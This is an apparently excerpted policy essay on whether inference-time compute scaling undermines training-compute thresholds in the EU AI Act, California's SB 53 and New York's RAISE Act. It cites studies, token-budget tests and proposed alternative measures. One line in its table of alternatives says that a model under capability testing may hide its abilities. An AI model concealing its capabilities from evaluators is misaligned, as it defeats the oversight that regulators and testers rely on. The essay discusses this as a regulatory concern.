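Raising the threshold to 10^26 could also exclude models that depend heavily on inference. Epoch AI gives no figure for o1 but thinks OpenAI probably built it on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, whose training compute is estimated at 3.8×10^25 operations. If o1 started from a model of that scale, it would have needed another 6.2×10^25 operations of training to reach 10^26, more than one and a half times the original amount. Without that much extra training, o1 would fall below the threshold however long it reasoned before answering, and the Commission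 would have to designate it to include it again.

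## Does inference scaling make the definitions obsolete?

Inference scaling makes the definitions partly obsolete. Extra compute at run time can make a model trained below a threshold about as capable as some models trained above it. But models trained with more compute also improve when they reason for longer, so the strongest models probably still use more training compute than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It seems less certain that they will exceed California's threshold of 10^26. Both thresholds also work poorly for small models that have learned from large ones.

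### How the argument runs

The argument starts from the claim that a model becomes more capable when it uses more compute at run time. If the gain is large enough, a model trained below a threshold can perform as well as models trained above it. The threshold then no longer identifies the most capable models, which was its purpose.

Hooker made part of this argument in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1-preview. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), she called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast. She also criticized them for leaving out inference techniques.

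Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, set out the full argument the following February. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggested a rule of thumb that converts extra inference into equivalent training. It counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP gets 10,000 times its usual inference compute, which is four orders of magnitude more. The rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model should perform about as well as one trained with 6×10^26 FLOP. (Ord's example gives 10^27.) It would perform like models above both thresholds even though its training compute is below them.

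Ord cautioned that many inference techniques reach a plateau, after which more compute doesn't help, and that a model at GPT-4's level might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. But companies were quickly increasing how much compute models could use before reaching that plateau. OpenAI had shown that its o3 model could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

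In February, Ord wrote that inference scaling threatened to "break" the whole approach. By October he had softened this conclusion, writing in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) that inference scaling "complicates" the use of thresholds. In the later version he added that regulators need not abandon them, since the most capable models will probably still be those that use a lot of compute in training.

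Other researchers noticed the same gap. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that the EU threshold might miss the real source of reasoning models' abilities unless compute "used for training" was interpreted quite broadly. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) surveyed the EU act, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging voluntary code, and found that none of them addressed inference. The survey did not cover California, where the same is true.

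Some critics of the thresholds argue instead that developers can now get the same ability from less training compute. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, point mainly to distillation, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers at Cravath, base their argument in *Beyond FLOPs* on new model designs that need less training. Lawmakers could partly fix this problem by lowering the thresholds, but the definitions would still not count inference.

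Neither Wiener nor Newsom is known to have addressed inference scaling, and it is unclear whether any other legislator has. Companies and lobbyists have taken sides on the threshold itself. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn report that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" when it endorsed SB 53, but noted that some powerful models might escape. Aden Hizkias of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called the threshold "an arbitrary proxy for capability and risk".

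### What extra run-time compute buys

The best evidence comes from testing one model at several inference budgets, which holds its training constant. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each model attacked two simulated computer networks, one of which took 32 steps to break into fully. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, and the person running the model needed no special skill.

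Models also performed better with larger token budgets in other tests. On a set of narrower hacking tasks, AISI found that models solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. On software engineering tasks, increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25%.

Each further gain of the same size also takes more compute. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate on its hacking tests. If a doubling adds 3 points, a tenfold increase adds about 10, and the next 10 points require another tenfold increase. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) derive the same pattern mathematically in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* by treating reasoning as a search through a network of skills.

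Some of this may not be inference scaling. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* would use the term only when a model gets better results by spending more relative to what a human would cost for the same task. An agent that runs out of tokens halfway through a 32-step attack may have just needed more time, as a larger model would too. In that case, the test shows that a small budget kept the model from finishing work it could do, but not that inference can replace training.

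### Can it lift a model over a threshold?

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested Ord's argument on public benchmark results. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed some 111,000 tokens to score 70%. Models trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million. The study concludes that saving one order of magnitude of training costs about 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference, or 25 times as much. (The two token counts quoted actually differ by a factor of 14, so the real exchange rate may be slightly better.)

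This almost exactly confirms Ord's rule, because 1 divided by 1.4 is about 0.7. The disagreement is about how far the exchange can go. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores plateaued in every period studied, and that models trained with more compute scored higher at any given token budget, so a jump from 10^24 to 10^27 is doubtful. But the largest useful budget has generally grown over time, and the study used mostly science and mathematics questions and left out methods that pick the best of many attempts. AISI's hacking tests involved much longer tasks and showed no plateau up to 100 million tokens.

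Extra inference compute can make up for a small gap in training compute much more easily than a large one. By Ord's rule, a model trained with 3.5×10^24 FLOP would need only about 4.5 times its usual inference compute to match one trained with 10^25. A model trained with 10^24 would need about 700 times its usual inference compute to match one trained with 10^26. Inference scaling is therefore most likely to matter for models just below a threshold.

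DeepSeek's R1 was such a model under the EU Act. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi puts R1's training compute at about 3.5×10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the EU threshold, and notes that R1 matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. This is good evidence that a model below the threshold could reach the frontier, but weaker evidence about inference, because o1 also reasons at length. Much of DeepSeek's advantage must have come from more efficient training, possibly including distillation. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used its models' outputs.

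Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, though it did better at coding and search. Epoch AI credits new post-training techniques, which taught models to reason and let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. That reduction is as large as the gap between the EU and California thresholds. But this comparison has a similar weakness, because the tenfold reduction combines the effects of better training and longer answers.

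Two open models that OpenAI released together allow a cleaner comparison of size. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, used nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b. Ruiloba Portilla found that it scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller model. On tau2-bench, where models act as customer service agents, the smaller model gained more. On harder tests, the larger model generally benefited more from extra inference. If dangerous tasks are among the hardest, as seems likely, it will be difficult for small models to catch up on them through inference alone.

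### Do the replies work for small models?

Both laws already count the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason, as defenders of the thresholds can point out, but until recently that training used little compute relative to the gains it made possible. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* separates two effects of this training on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Reinforcement learning raised scores by 6 percentage points with answers of the same length, and by another 28 by teaching the model to use reasoning chains up to 30 times as long. The second gain also depended on run-time compute, which the laws don't count.

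This reply is getting stronger for large models. Ord notes that xAI used about 10^26 FLOP on post-training for Grok 4, nearly enough to reach California's threshold by itself. The reply works less well for distilled models, whose totals exclude the teacher's reinforcement learning. The compute used to generate the teacher's answers may count in the EU, but it could add little. The cost of running models is also falling, by a median factor of 73 a year on one broad index that Ruiloba Portilla examined.

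Another reply, that leading models exceed the thresholds anyway, was true of the EU threshold in 2025 but often not of California's. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. California's threshold is about five times GPT-4's compute, so these models would have fallen below it, and SB 53 would not have required a transparency report for them, even from a company that had already trained a larger model.

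Epoch AI expected the shift toward post-training to be temporary. Companies had put their limited compute into post-training because it brought large returns, and would need bigger training runs once those returns shrank. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. But even if all the leading models now exceed 10^26 operations, open models small enough to run on a personal computer trail the frontier by less than a year, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. The thresholds can still identify the companies that first develop an ability, but they do little to track that ability once smaller models have it.

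The most common defense of training-compute thresholds is that they are only a first filter. Ansari accepts this, calling thresholds a useful pre-screen that can't govern what happens after training. Meyers and colleagues think the EU threshold helped get enforcement started, and expect it to matter less as officials learn to judge models directly. But a first filter only works if someone also checks what it leaves out. The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, whereas SB 53 gives no agency the power to add models below its threshold.

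Meyers and colleagues argue that a small model distilled from a large one probably inherits some of its risks. On their reading of the Commission's guidelines, the distilled model belongs to the original model's lifecycle if the same provider makes it, but not if another company does. A small model that OpenAI distilled from its own large model might therefore share the large model's classification, while a competitor's distilled version would be classified by its own compute total. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, deals with distillation more directly. It uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and $100 million, and Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn report that it also covers models distilled from those above the threshold. It does not appear to count inference either.

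### What could lawmakers use instead?

Each alternative would catch models that the present definitions miss, but would also bring new costs.

| Measure | What it would add | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training plus all inference | Heavily used models of any size | Mostly tracks popularity, and nobody knows the total at release |
| A lower threshold for reasoning models | Models such as DeepSeek-R1 | Covers many more developers |
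| A declared run-time limit | Models sold with very large reasoning budgets | Cannot bind people who download a model |
| Capability tests | Dangerous models, however developers made them | Results come only after training, and a model may hide its abilities |
| The developer's size or spending | Small models from large companies | Misses small companies and covers harmless models |
| Number of users | Widely used models | Misses dangerous models with few users |

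Counting inference compute toward the threshold would also change what the law regulates. Ord points out that the current thresholds separate dangerous objects from harmless ones. A combined threshold would depend on how someone uses a model, so the law could cover the same model for one customer but not for another.

Ord suggests keeping the 10^26 FLOP threshold for all models and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from a lot of inference. This would cover DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, which used about 4.9×10^24 FLOP, but not gpt-oss-20b, which used 5.5×10^23. The developer would still know a model's training compute before release. But reasoning is now a standard feature, so 10^24 could become the threshold for most models. Ord concedes that the idea makes the law more complex and its boundaries less clear.

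Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can choose for each call to the model, and then test for dangerous abilities at that budget. This is easy for a company that runs its own model. But one agent's task can involve hundreds of calls, so the limit on each call is a poor measure of the total reasoning used for a task.

Capability tests come closest to measuring what lawmakers care about, provided testers use large inference budgets. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, one attempt of 100 million tokens takes about 8×10^19 FLOP, ignoring the extra compute that long texts require. A thousand such attempts would take less than 1% of the compute at the EU threshold. A large developer could easily afford that, though an outside tester might not. The budgets needed may also keep growing, because The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds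 standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that newer models benefit most from larger budgets.

The EU already uses part of this approach. Its code of practice, according to Ord, requires developers of the most advanced models to take inference compute into account. This requirement applies only once a model is in the systemic-risk class. Ord thinks the AI Act would also allow regulators to classify models using capability tests run with large inference budgets, but that SB 53 would not.

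Meyers and colleagues suggest the number of users as a simple alternative, since it doesn't depend on how a developer built the model and is hard to manipulate. It suits risks that grow with the number of people exposed better than it suits weapons risks, where a single user might be enough to cause harm.

OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Much of that pays for experiments, which the EU count leaves out. A rule based on a company's spending would have kept OpenAI in scope however it divided its compute between training and inference. SB 53's revenue test cannot do this, because it applies only to developers that have already passed 10^26. A pure spending rule would probably miss a small company that distilled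 a dangerous model cheaply, so lawmakers would still need some way to examine individual models.
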